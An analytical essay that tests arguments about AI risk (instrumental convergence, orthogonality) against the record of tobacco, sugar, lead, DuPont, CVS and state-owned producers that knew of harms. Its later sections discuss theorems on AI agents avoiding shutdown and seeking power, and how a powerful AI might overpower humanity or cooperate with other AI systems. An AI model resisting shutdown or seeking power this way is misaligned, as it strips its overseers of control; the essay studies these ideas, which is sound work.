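The Soviet state had different goals from a corporation, and it also hid evidence of harm. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The government moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years, but it did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989. It had no regulator or lawsuit to fear, but secrecy helped it hide its weapons program from the United States and protect its reputation for competence. The case supports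 the thesis only weakly, because everything at Mayak was already secret. Officials may have hidden the accident as a matter of routine, without ever deciding what to do about evidence of harm.

South Africa's government under President Thabo Mbeki is another possible case. According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (de Camargo, 2026), Mbeki delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs against AIDS for as long as possible, with support from scientists who lacked the relevant expertise, and an estimated 300,000 people died unnecessarily. Profit doesn't explain this well, since the drug companies wanted to sell the drugs. De Camargo suggests that Mbeki's supposedly anti-colonial agenda may have mattered more, along with the influence of people promoting alternative treatments. But his government disputed evidence that was already public. If he sincerely disbelieved it, the deaths resulted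 from error, not from a strategy for protecting some other goal.

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) gives a more systematic picture by comparing the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank whose physicists and their associates played down global warming in the 1980s. The institute had no product to sell, and Goldberg and Vandenberg describe its physicists as eager to stay close to government.

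A study of five organizations identified 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt. All of the organizations used five of these tactics: exaggerating small flaws in unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using extreme language such as "junk science", and gaining improper influence over government. Four of the organizations hid incriminating information. Only the tobacco industry altered its product to make it seem healthier.

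The overlap in tactics is more than chance would suggest, but not far more. Goldberg and Vandenberg found that each organization used about 17 of the 28 tactics on average. If each had picked its tactics at random, about two would be expected to turn up in all five cases, and five did. The researchers also drew up the list from these same cases, beginning with tobacco. They did not search the literature systematically, and they say they may have missed some tactics and had to infer intent.

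They also found that tactics depend on the audience. Attacks on a study's design are aimed at scientists, while appeals to the mass media are aimed at the public. This counts in favor of the thesis, because organizations that have to persuade the same scientists, officials, judges and voters might settle on similar methods whatever they ultimately want.

But the study can't show how common such conduct is, because Goldberg and Vandenberg chose organizations with a well-documented record of it. Bostrom's thesis is about what many agents are likely to do. To test it, someone would have to start with a sample of organizations that had learned they were doing harm, including those that promptly announced it, and count how many suppressed the evidence.

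### Tactics that passed from one industry to another

The organizations may also have learned from each other. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) compares instrumental convergence to convergent evolution in biology, in which a feature such as flight evolves independently more than once. Biologists don't count a feature as convergent if two species inherited it from a common ancestor. If one industry taught the others to manufacture doubt, their similar conduct is closer to inheritance than to convergence.

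Robert Hockett is the clearest link between the sugar and cigarette industries. He was scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation from 1943 to 1953. On the day he heard that the cigarette companies were forming a research committee, he wrote to apply, enclosing a 16-page résumé. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (Neurath, 2025) reprints much of the letter. Hockett wrote that his research program had "exonerated sugar of most of the charges that had been laid against it", and that the cigarette industry faced a very similar challenge. The committee made him its associate scientific director, and he stayed for three decades.

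About ten years before he moved to tobacco, Hockett had worked on the sugar industry's problems with Bert Goss of Hill & Knowlton, John Hill's public relations firm. Goss became a leading manager of the tobacco campaign. Ancel Keys and Fredrick Stare, two nutrition researchers whom the sugar foundation had funded, also began receiving tobacco grants. Hockett later arranged for Stare's department at Harvard to pass tobacco money to Carl Seltzer, an anthropologist who argued that some people's genes dispose them both to smoke and to develop heart disease. Fisher had made a similar argument about lung cancer. In his article, Neurath argues against adding fluoride to drinking water, and his claims about fluoride are much more contentious than his account of Hockett, which is based on Hockett's own letters.

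The sugar industry's method differed from tobacco's. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015), the industry knew by 1950 at the latest that sugar damages teeth, and the evidence was too strong to deny. In its annual report for that year, the industry's foundation said its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In the late 1960s the industry helped pay for research on a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up plaque.

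The industry also influenced the government's research. In 1969 the National Institute of Dental Research was planning a program to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. Eight of the nine members of the committee that would set the program's priorities also sat on a panel that the sugar industry convened that October. The industry then submitted a report to the institute, and 78 percent of it appeared in the institute's first call for research proposals in 1971. The call left out research that could have hurt the industry, such as measuring which foods cause the most decay. Kearns and colleagues relied on one collection of industry papers and could not interview the people involved, but they could compare the industry's report with the institute's call line by line.

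So Hockett can't have given the cigarette companies a complete plan, since they denied that their product was harmful, while the sugar industry had tried to work around the harm from its own. But he could offer experience in paying respectable scientists to do research that suited an industry.

The lead industry used that method before the sugar industry did, although Neurath lists lead among the industries whose tactics mirrored those of sugar. GM signed its contract with the Bureau of Mines in 1923, seven years before the sugar industry began paying for research on tooth decay and twenty years before Hockett's foundation began. Kehoe's rule dates from 1925. Unless someone like Hockett carried the method from lead to sugar, the two industries probably arrived at it separately. In that case, at least two industries that wanted profit would have invented it independently. The Marshall Institute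 is weaker evidence of convergence, because by the 1980s its physicists could learn from thirty years of the tobacco campaign.

Copying is compatible with the instrumental convergence thesis, because companies have a reason to copy whatever seems to work, and Bostrom doesn't require each agent to discover a useful goal alone. But when companies copy a tactic, its adoption is weaker evidence that it's useful. Hockett was applying for a job and Hill & Knowlton was selling a service, so both had reason to exaggerate what such a campaign could do. Companies can also learn the opposite lesson, as Shell did when it left the Global Climate Coalition.

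### What the theorems prove

Mathematics might show what agents with most possible goals would do, which historical cases can't. Turner and colleagues use a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and settle in one of three other states, and it maximizes only its average reward in the long run. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so carrying on is best in the other 18.

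Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. In many environments where an agent can be shut down, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid shutdown and keep options open. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favor staying alive over dying at once, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

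Here *V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R* is the reward at *s* itself, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. E is the average over possible reward functions. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state where the agent can go on to settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

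Suppressing evidence fits this idea of power better than most of the items on Bostrom's list. A limit of 60 units only removes options, so it can't help the firm reach its goal, whatever that goal is. The limit hurts every owner who would have made more than 60 units and doesn't affect the rest.

The theorems apply only to agents that always choose the best course in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Turner (2022) extended the results to many agents that do not always choose the best course in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

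The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to hoard resources. Similarly, suppressing evidence is worth pursuing for the firm only if it costs less than the $3,200 it saves.

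Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would probably do. He finds that it leans toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources, and calls the thesis "mostly false". Preferring acts that allow more choices later can even endanger survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. It will probably play. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects one of the tendencies Gallow accepts, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

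The tendencies Gallow describes don't clearly predict whether a company would suppress evidence. Delaying regulation keeps more choices available to the company, but a suppression campaign could also leave more to chance because someone may expose it.

Critics of Gallow point out that two particular plans can be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all of the best plans begin with the same step, such as filing a tax return. Gallow replied that his assumptions about rationality are standard and that critics should object instead to how he spreads probability over possible desires. He asked anyone who disagreed with that method to propose a better one.

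Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates what is useful from what agents will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent will therefore suppress evidence only if doing so is useful and the agent doesn't care enough about honesty or the victims to refuse. Tobacco executives who approved false statements met both conditions, but instrumental convergence concerns only the first.

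Thorstad also objects to Turner's theorems. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, entering Dreamland would be the best choice under most goals. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to fix. But if they would see that Dreamland is little different from shutdown, then counting states is of little use in predicting how they will behave.

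He also argues that an agent acts on the goals it has, so we can learn little about its conduct from the fact that most rearrangements of those goals would make it resist shutdown. This applies strongly to companies, which investors set up to make money. We don't need a theorem about random goals to predict that the firm will resist a charge that costs it $3,200 a year. We would also learn little about agents with other goals from more examples of profit-seeking firms suppressing evidence.

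Tarsney defends a weaker version of the thesis. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim about power, but proves that no measure of power can rank all of an agent's options without some knowledge of its final goals. An oil company in 1990 could have fought the evidence, supported a worldwide tax or moved into other kinds of energy, and it isn't obvious which would have left it with the most power. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Companies have to deal with rivals, courts and governments, so their record is a poor test of that prediction.

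## Does knowing about a harm lead a firm to care about it?

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent can understand the world very well without coming to share human values. The companies' record gives this idea some support. Exxon's climate forecasts were about as good as those of university scientists, Philip Morris had expert chemists, and DuPont found C8 in local tap water years before its neighbors knew the chemical existed. All three learned of a harm, and the knowledge alone did not make them stop. These cases are a problem for the view that understanding a harm always brings enough concern to prevent it.

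These cases are much weaker evidence for the whole thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The companies all wanted some mixture of revenue, profit and growth, which is a tiny part of the range of possible goals. They could do more than any one person, but their ideas came from human minds, so the cases show little about what a far more intelligent agent would want. In most cases, weak concern for the victims would explain the company's conduct just as well as no concern at all.

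Someone who believes that moral knowledge moves people to act could also reply that tobacco executives knew cigarettes killed people but may never have accepted that selling them was wrong. If so, they lacked the belief that was supposed to move them. This reply is hard to refute, but anyone who makes it concedes that an agent can know all the medical facts and still keep selling cigarettes.

A more serious difficulty is that companies consist of people, and most people don't want to kill anyone. If a company gives deaths no weight, something must have weakened its members' concern or kept it from affecting the company's decisions.

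### How a company loses its members' concern

People who hate the idea of selling cigarettes don't apply for jobs at tobacco companies, so some of the concern about harm never enters the firm. *Involving Moral and Ethical Principles in Safety Management Systems* adds that organizations can hire people who find it easier to excuse harmful conduct. Promotion can then reduce the share of objectors among managers without anyone planning it. Suppose that half of a company's recruits would object to a harmful product, and that objectors are half as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion. Among those promoted four times, only about 6 percent would object.

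*Tobacco or Healthy Children* argues that decent people with a blind spot can run a tobacco company. They see a thriving business that treats its workers well and helps the community, and they think of its medical critics as a fringe.

Jeffrey Wigand, the tobacco industry's best-known dissenter, joined it because he wanted to reduce the harm from smoking. He had worked in health care companies for 25 years when Brown & Williamson hired him to lead its research and develop a safer cigarette. In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*, Wigand (2007) recalled executives telling him in his interviews that nicotine was highly addictive and that smoking caused fatal diseases. After he started in January 1989, the company sent him to its outside law firm for three days, where lawyers told him that no studies linked tobacco to ill health.

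That September, senior scientists from the parent company, British American Tobacco, and its affiliates met in Vancouver. They agreed that nicotine was addictive and discussed how to make a safer product. The minutes ran to 12 pages. Thomas Sandefur, the president of Brown & Williamson, had a company lawyer shorten them. The lawyer, who had not been at the meeting, cut them to two and a half pages and left out the discussions. In January 1990 the parent company's lawyers told the scientists that a lawyer would review every stage of their research and communications.

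Guardino and Daynard, in *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”*, found the same practice in the industry's internal documents. Lawyers also told scientists not to publish potentially damaging results, and tried to bring sensitive papers under attorney-client privilege. They did this to win lawsuits, but it also kept findings from other employees who might have acted on them. For example, a marketing manager who saw only the short version of the minutes would have had less reason to feel guilty about his work.

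Dividing up the work has a similar effect. According to Stanford News, the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people overcome their reluctance to harm others more easily when each does only a small part of the task. If a company with 10,000 employees sold cigarettes that killed 50,000 people a year, that would be five deaths a year for each employee, but no chemist, accountant or truck driver there could name a smoker they would have saved by staying home.

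Wigand understood his own part, and after a year he no longer believed the company wanted safer products. He stayed three more years. He earned $300,000 a year, had a mortgage, and needed good health insurance because one of his daughters was seriously ill. He later said he would probably have spoken out then if he had known his family would be protected. So an employee who needs the pay can keep quiet about a harm and still worry about it.

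Wigand's final dispute with Brown & Williamson was about coumarin, a flavoring. The industry had removed it from cigarettes between 1986 and 1988, but the company still used it in pipe tobacco. Wigand attributes the difference to a rule that made companies report the ingredients of cigarettes, but not pipe tobacco, to the government. In August 1992 he received a draft government report that classified coumarin as a carcinogen, and he urged Sandefur to take it out. Sandefur told him to look for a substitute but refused to remove coumarin in the meantime, because taste and sales would suffer. Wigand put his objections in a memo, and the company fired him in March 1993.

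The company later sued him for telling a colleague his salary, and stopped his severance pay and health coverage until he signed a stricter secrecy agreement. In April 1994 he watched Sandefur and six other tobacco chief executives testify to Congress that nicotine was not addictive. The next month he began secretly helping the FDA, under the code name "Research". When his allegation that Sandefur had lied became public, the company's lawyers denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*.

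Wigand had reason to resent his former employer, so his account of private conversations deserves some caution. But the documents that Guardino and Daynard studied support what he said about the lawyers. His case also shows why one senior person's concern may have no effect on a company's decisions. Brown & Williamson could replace him, and the company's treatment of him warned anyone else thinking of objecting.

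Even if an objector persuades his superiors, competition may keep them from acting. If a safer product costs more or tastes worse, customers may buy from a rival, and the managers who chose it may lose their jobs. But competition would not explain one decision that Wigand describes. In 1994 he reviewed about 2,400 research documents for the television network CBS and concluded that by June 1976 Philip Morris had developed a cigarette that was less likely to start fires and matched Marlboro in taste, cost and appearance. He estimated that such a cigarette could prevent 800 to 1,000 deaths a year, but the company shelved it.

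If he read the documents correctly, this is unusually strong evidence of indifference, since a company with even a slight concern for the victims would have switched. But he may have missed a cost. Selling a fire-safe cigarette, for instance, might have helped people sue Philip Morris over fires that its ordinary cigarettes had caused.

### Moral disengagement

People inside a company can also convince themselves that the harm is justified. According to Bandura's theory in *Selective moral disengagement (2002)*, people usually avoid conduct they would condemn themselves for. Moral disengagement is his term for switching off this self-censure, which lets people do harm and keep their self-respect. They might give the harm a worthy purpose, as Frank Howard did when he called the lead additive a "gift of God", or blame the victims, as Midgley did after the deaths at Bayway. They can also use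 bland language, pass responsibility to someone else or dispute the consequences.

*Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009), which Bandura co-wrote, looked for these methods in internal documents and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and from industries that exposed workers to silica dust. Each industry had used all but one of the methods. This shows that the justifications were common, but not that they worked on the people who gave them.

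Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, doubt that such statements reveal much about anyone's conscience. Tobacco executives defending a lawsuit have good reason not to mention any regret they feel. Internal documents are better evidence, although lawyers edited those at Brown & Williamson.

Dahl and Waltzer also think that many people whom Bandura describes as disengaged are weighing one principle against another. Bandura's examples of moral justification include Alvin York, a conscientious objector who came to believe that God sometimes permits war and won the Medal of Honor in the First World War. Dahl and Waltzer reply that people can sincerely judge that violence is sometimes necessary, and feel torn about it. A cigarette executive might likewise have thought that adults' freedom to choose mattered more than preventing the harm, though that would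 not justify deceiving them.

If Bandura is right, the companies fit the orthogonality thesis poorly. People who must talk themselves out of concern were concerned to begin with, so knowing about the harm did tend to produce concern, which the organization then overcame. A defender of the thesis can answer that the concern came from human nature, not intelligence. The corporate cases can't settle this, because every company's members are human.

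### Whether profit is the final goal

In a 1970 essay in *The New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. In his view, executives work for the shareholders, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He argued that an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires, at the company's expense, is spending other people's money on a cause they didn't choose, and that shareholders who care about it can give to it themselves.

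Friedman wrote about what executives ought to do, so his essay isn't evidence of what companies want. He also said companies must compete "without deception or fraud", a condition the cigarette companies broke for decades.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (who also co-wrote the DuPont study) replied in a 2017 paper that companies should maximize shareholders' welfare, which includes their moral concerns. They accept Friedman's division of labor where shareholders can do good as cheaply as the company can. But preventing harm is often much cheaper than repairing it. DuPont could have built an incinerator for $18.8 million in 1984, whereas no shareholder could later have used that sum to remove C8 from people's blood.

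Their argument also shows how shareholders' concern can disappear. Suppose DuPont had a million shares, each with a different owner, and the incinerator would have prevented all $369 million of harm. It would have cost each owner $18.80. If the owners had voted, most decent people would probably have chosen to pay that much to spare others the harm.

Now suppose a bidder who doesn't intend to build the incinerator offers $10 a share more than the shares are worth with it. Each owner can see that her one share is very unlikely to decide the outcome, so she may as well take the $10. If they all reason this way, the bidder gets the company and the pollution continues, though most of them would have voted to stop it. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". It depends on shareholders feeling responsible only for decisions they can affect, but not on any of them being greedy.

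Managers also have aims of their own. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in a 2003 paper by studying American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Once the laws protected managers, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. If managers had wanted only profit, the protection should have made little difference. They seem to have wanted a quieter life and better relations with their staff.

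A typical company therefore pursues profit less single-mindedly than Russell's description implies. This weakens the comparison with a machine that has one fixed objective, but it doesn't make companies kinder to outsiders. Managers who use their freedom to raise their colleagues' pay may still not care about people who drink the water downstream.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In March 1988 DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making them. CFCs were then used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 two chemists had suggested that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and it asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists investigated.

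DuPont appeared to keep its promise. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical paper by Greenpeace. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3 percent of its ozone. Within a week, senior managers had decided to end production. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects "one time that week".

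Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why DuPont may have supported limits on CFCs even if nobody there cared about the harm. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, which left American factories with too much capacity. Prices, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and the main CFCs earned little. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, with higher margins and fewer competitors. But customers wouldn't pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. It had supported international limits since September 1986, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production.

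Patent records are evidence against the simpler explanation that DuPont already had the substitutes and wanted to profit from them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and found few of either before 1987. After the Montreal agreement, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent compared with similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 percent. Patents climbed gradually, whereas they should have jumped as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

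DuPont was therefore taking a risk, though a company can take a risk for profit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, substitutes for the most important uses were at least five years away, and one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies later switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont lost some of the market it had hoped to keep.

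DuPont's decision on C8, only four years earlier, makes a useful comparison.

| | C8 in 1984 | CFCs in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew about the danger | Mainly DuPont and its supplier | Scientists and governments worldwide |
| Profit from carrying on | About $1.1 billion | Small, with tighter limits likely |
| Effect of changing course | At least $18.8 million in costs, with no new sales | A chance to sell dearer substitutes |
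| Decision | Carried on and more than doubled production | Announced a phase-out |

The prospect of profit explains both decisions, while concern for the victims explains only the second. The comparison is imperfect, because different divisions ran the two businesses and the executives of 1984 may have persuaded themselves that C8 was harmless at low doses. Still, Shapira and Zingales found that company insiders called C8 their "number one legal issue", so they knew it could cause serious trouble.

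The scientific evidence did affect the CFC decision, and it explains why DuPont acted in March 1988 and not a year later. But managers also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, which would have been reason enough to act even for a company indifferent to the ozone layer.

### CVS and cigarettes

In February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, including what smokers spent on other goods. This was less than 2 percent of its revenue, but it would reduce profit by about 17 cents a share, or roughly $200 million a year. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, said that selling tobacco was inconsistent with the company's purpose of helping people improve their health.

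Proctor's method gives a rough idea of how much concern this would have required. Tobacco itself made up about $1.5 billion of the lost sales. At an assumed $6 a pack, that is 250 million packs, or 5 billion cigarettes, which would cause about 5,000 deaths at one death per million cigarettes. If every customer had quit, CVS would have given up $40,000 for each death it prevented. If 99 in 100 had bought their cigarettes elsewhere, it would have given up $4 million per death prevented, about half of what the FDA considered a life worth. A company with far less concern for these deaths than the government had would have stopped selling cigarettes decades earlier.

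CVS had known about the danger for as long as everyone else, but its business had changed. In 2007 it had merged with Caremark, which manages prescription drug plans for employers and insurers, and it was opening clinics in its stores. Cigarettes were a small, shrinking and embarrassing product for a company that wanted contracts with hospitals and health plans. CVS said it had found ways to make up for the lost profit. Later in 2014, it began offering clients drug plans that charged patients more at pharmacies that sold tobacco.

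Even so, CVS is more likely than DuPont to have acted out of real concern. It gave up a reliable profit for an uncertain gain, no law was about to force it to, and its main rival, Walgreens, kept selling cigarettes. Perhaps some executives had wanted to stop for years and could finally make a business case for it. The decision also seems to have done some good. CVS's own researchers reported in 2017 that people who had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely than other smokers to stop buying them.

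*Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* gives further examples from the food industry. Michael Mudd, a vice-president at Kraft, led an effort in the mid-2000s to end marketing in schools and set nutritional standards for what the company sold in school vending machines. Pepsi greatly increased its share of healthier products under chief executive Indra Nooyi, while its revenue nearly doubled. A leader's concern can evidently change what a company sells. It's harder to find a company that gave up a lot of profit over a long period for this reason, and such a company would be less likely to survive competition or a takeover.

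### Producers owned by governments

State-owned companies can also neglect harms they know about, so private shareholders' demand for profit is not the whole problem. China's state tobacco monopoly makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes and is effectively the same organization as the agency that regulates the trade. Smoking kills around a million people a year in China. The government accepts the medical evidence, ratified the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control in 2005 and pays part of the cost of treating smokers.

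The Chinese government also receives around 1.5 trillion yuan (about $210 billion) a year in taxes and profits from the industry. On sales of about 2.4 trillion cigarettes, that is nearly 9 cents a cigarette, or almost $90,000 per death at Proctor's rate. A private manufacturer makes only about $10,000 per death. A government that collects both the tax and the profit therefore loses more money when a smoker quits, although it could replace some of it with other taxes. It also has to consider tobacco farmers and provinces such as Yunnan that depend on the crop.

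National oil companies vary more. Saudi Aramco and Gazprom pay for much of what their governments do, and both have kept producing. Norway, which owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, has taxed carbon dioxide from its offshore platforms since 1991, and its national investment fund has excluded tobacco companies since 2010. Yet Norway still exports oil and gas, and buyers release most of the carbon when they burn the fuel abroad. Denmark went further in 2020, when it canceled future licensing rounds and decided to end North Sea production by 2050. Its fields were already in decline, so it gave up less than Norway or Saudi Arabia would have by doing the same.

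These producers show that companies without private owners can also continue with a known harm. They widen the range of goals in the evidence a little, from profit to public revenue, jobs and influence abroad, but an organization can measure all of these more easily than deaths decades later. Norway and Denmark also suggest that voters can make concern about harm one of a producer's goals, at least when that isn't too expensive.

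### How the choice of cases affects the result

Writers who compare companies with AI choose tobacco, lead and oil because those industries became notorious, so their examples are a misleading guide to how companies usually respond when they learn of a harm. Suppose 1,000 companies discover that a product is dangerous. Nine hundred quietly withdraw it and 100 keep selling it. Courts later open the files of 20 of the companies that kept selling, and a historian learns of only one of the withdrawals. The historian then has 21 cases, and in 95 percent of them the company kept selling, compared with 10 percent of all 1,000 companies.

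The record can also be biased in the opposite direction, because companies that successfully hide a harm never appear in it. DuPont might have been missing too if a farmer's family had not happened to know the right lawyer. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

A single case can refute a general claim, even if it comes from a biased sample. DuPont's record refutes the belief that respected companies never pollute on a large scale. Likewise, one well-documented case of a company that understood a harm and gave it no weight would refute the claim that companies that understand a harm always care about it.

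## What the comparison can show about AI

Someone may compare an AI with a cigarette company to explain an idea, to prove that something can happen, or to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Explaining an idea requires only a clear example, and proving that something can happen requires one sound case. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe requires evidence about agents that resemble future AI systems in the relevant ways.

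The comparison explains well how an AI could cause harm without malice. Most people already accept that a company can sell a deadly product without hating its customers, whereas a machine whose goal is to make paperclips sounds like a joke. But the comparison can also mislead readers, who may picture greedy executives and assume that a machine without greed would be safe, although the argument doesn't depend on greed. They may also expect harm from AI to take decades and leave most people alive.

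The corporate record shows that agents made of people, working under laws and pursuing money, can understand a harm and continue to cause it. Whether a machine can do the same is a separate question, which researchers have been testing directly since 2025. Most of the disagreement is about how likely that is.

### Whether fear of AI is really fear of capitalism

Chiang used the comparison to argue against worrying about superintelligent AI. He wrote that technology billionaires expect such an AI to stop at nothing because they built their own companies that way. He found it ironic that people hoped to align a machine's goals with human goals when society had not done this for Facebook or Amazon.

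Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines would be alike in some ways. For example, everyone at Facebook knows that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He argued that this likeness cannot show that the danger from AI is imaginary. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist.

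Alexander was also suspicious of the claim that people who fear AI are projecting their own faults onto it. He had seen a patient who feared that her husband hated their children. Her therapists told her that she must secretly hate the children herself, then learned that the husband was abusing them. One could equally say that Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming because of their own misconduct, but that would have no bearing on whether the climate is warming. Alexander added that the theory that AI is dangerous came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

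His example of the star also counts against using the comparison to prove that AI is dangerous. Stars show that fusion releases energy, but an engineer has to study a particular power plant to learn whether it will work.

Alexander offered to answer Chiang if he made an argument about AI itself, and Chiang later made one. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. In the Ezra Klein interview, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. That claim is easier to defend than the one about projection, because a company can do harm with an obedient AI whether or not superintelligence is built.

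The economist Joshua Gans complained in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* that Chiang's essay never settles whether AI is a problem. If the fear of AI is absurd because it copies an exaggerated idea of corporate power, Chiang should have shown that the idea is exaggerated, but he spent most of the essay insisting that the power is real. Gans thought Chiang overstated that power. He said Google, Facebook and Amazon do have market power, but they also attract a lot of antitrust attention, which restrains them.

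Chiang and Gans also disagreed about why Facebook had no paid version without advertisements. Chiang took this as proof that the company's goal was to show people advertisements. Gans thought a more likely reason was that few users would pay more than Facebook earned by advertising to them, so the advertisements couldn't be very annoying. In his view, Facebook had "found balance" and was nothing like a machine obsessed with placing ads.

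Gans is probably right about the prices, but the balance doesn't show concern for users. Annoyed users leave, so a company that cared only about revenue would also limit its advertisements.

### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, used the comparison to argue against the people who make it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she set out the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, then replaced "AI" with "corporation".

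| Step | The argument about AI | The same argument about corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | People will build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful | People set up companies that pursue goals, because such companies are useful |
| Values | Nobody knows how to specify human values, and most other goals conflict with them | Nobody knows how to write human values into a company's aims, and revenue conflicts with them |
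| Temptation | A bad goal can pay well until the system is strong enough to do obvious harm | Maximizing revenue can pay well until the company is strong enough to do obvious harm |
| Control | Such systems could take control of the future, quickly or by degrees | Companies can do things far beyond any one person, and they gather wealth and influence |
| Result | The future will probably be very bad | The future will probably be very bad |

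Grace admits that a few parts of the AI argument don't apply to companies. No company gets its goals from machine learning, for example. The rest is recognizable, and tobacco, lead and oil fit the middle rows closely. The argument fails in the last row. Companies have caused serious problems, but people and governments have more or less kept them under control, and hardly anyone expects companies to cause human extinction.

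Grace argued that if companies are safer because they consist of people, aren't clever enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently, the argument about AI should include that reason and show that it doesn't apply to AI. She thought the danger was a reasonable concern, but didn't see how anyone could be confident of disaster.

Humanity's survival should reassure us about AI only to the extent that the argument implied companies would have ruined the world by now. Suppose a woman thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound and that, if it is, companies had a 90 percent chance of ruining the world by now. Since they haven't, she should lower her estimate from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But if the argument applies only to agents stronger than everyone else put together, it implied nothing about companies, and her estimate should stay at 50 percent.

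### Power, and the comparison with governments

Defenders of the standard argument usually choose the second version. A company has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs a small share of the world's people, who don't all want the same thing and are hard to coordinate. But developers can keep making AI systems more capable, and might continue until the systems could overpower everyone else.

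This answers Grace, but it also limits what the corporate cases can show. If companies are too weak for their restraint to be reassuring evidence about AI, their misconduct can't show that AI will destroy humanity either. The misconduct still shows that agents of moderate power do serious harm when it is profitable and nobody stops them.

It's also unclear how strong an AI would have to be to take over. A modern soldier could defeat many ancient ones but can't take over a modern country alone, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. Other AI systems might keep a dangerous one in check in the same way, unless they cooperated with it. A bad outcome could also come more slowly, for example if people still owned the economy on paper but found it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it.

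Governments may be a better comparison than companies, because the largest are far more powerful than any company. Several hold nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them. Governments that gained great power over their own people have sometimes brought disaster on them. No government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever.

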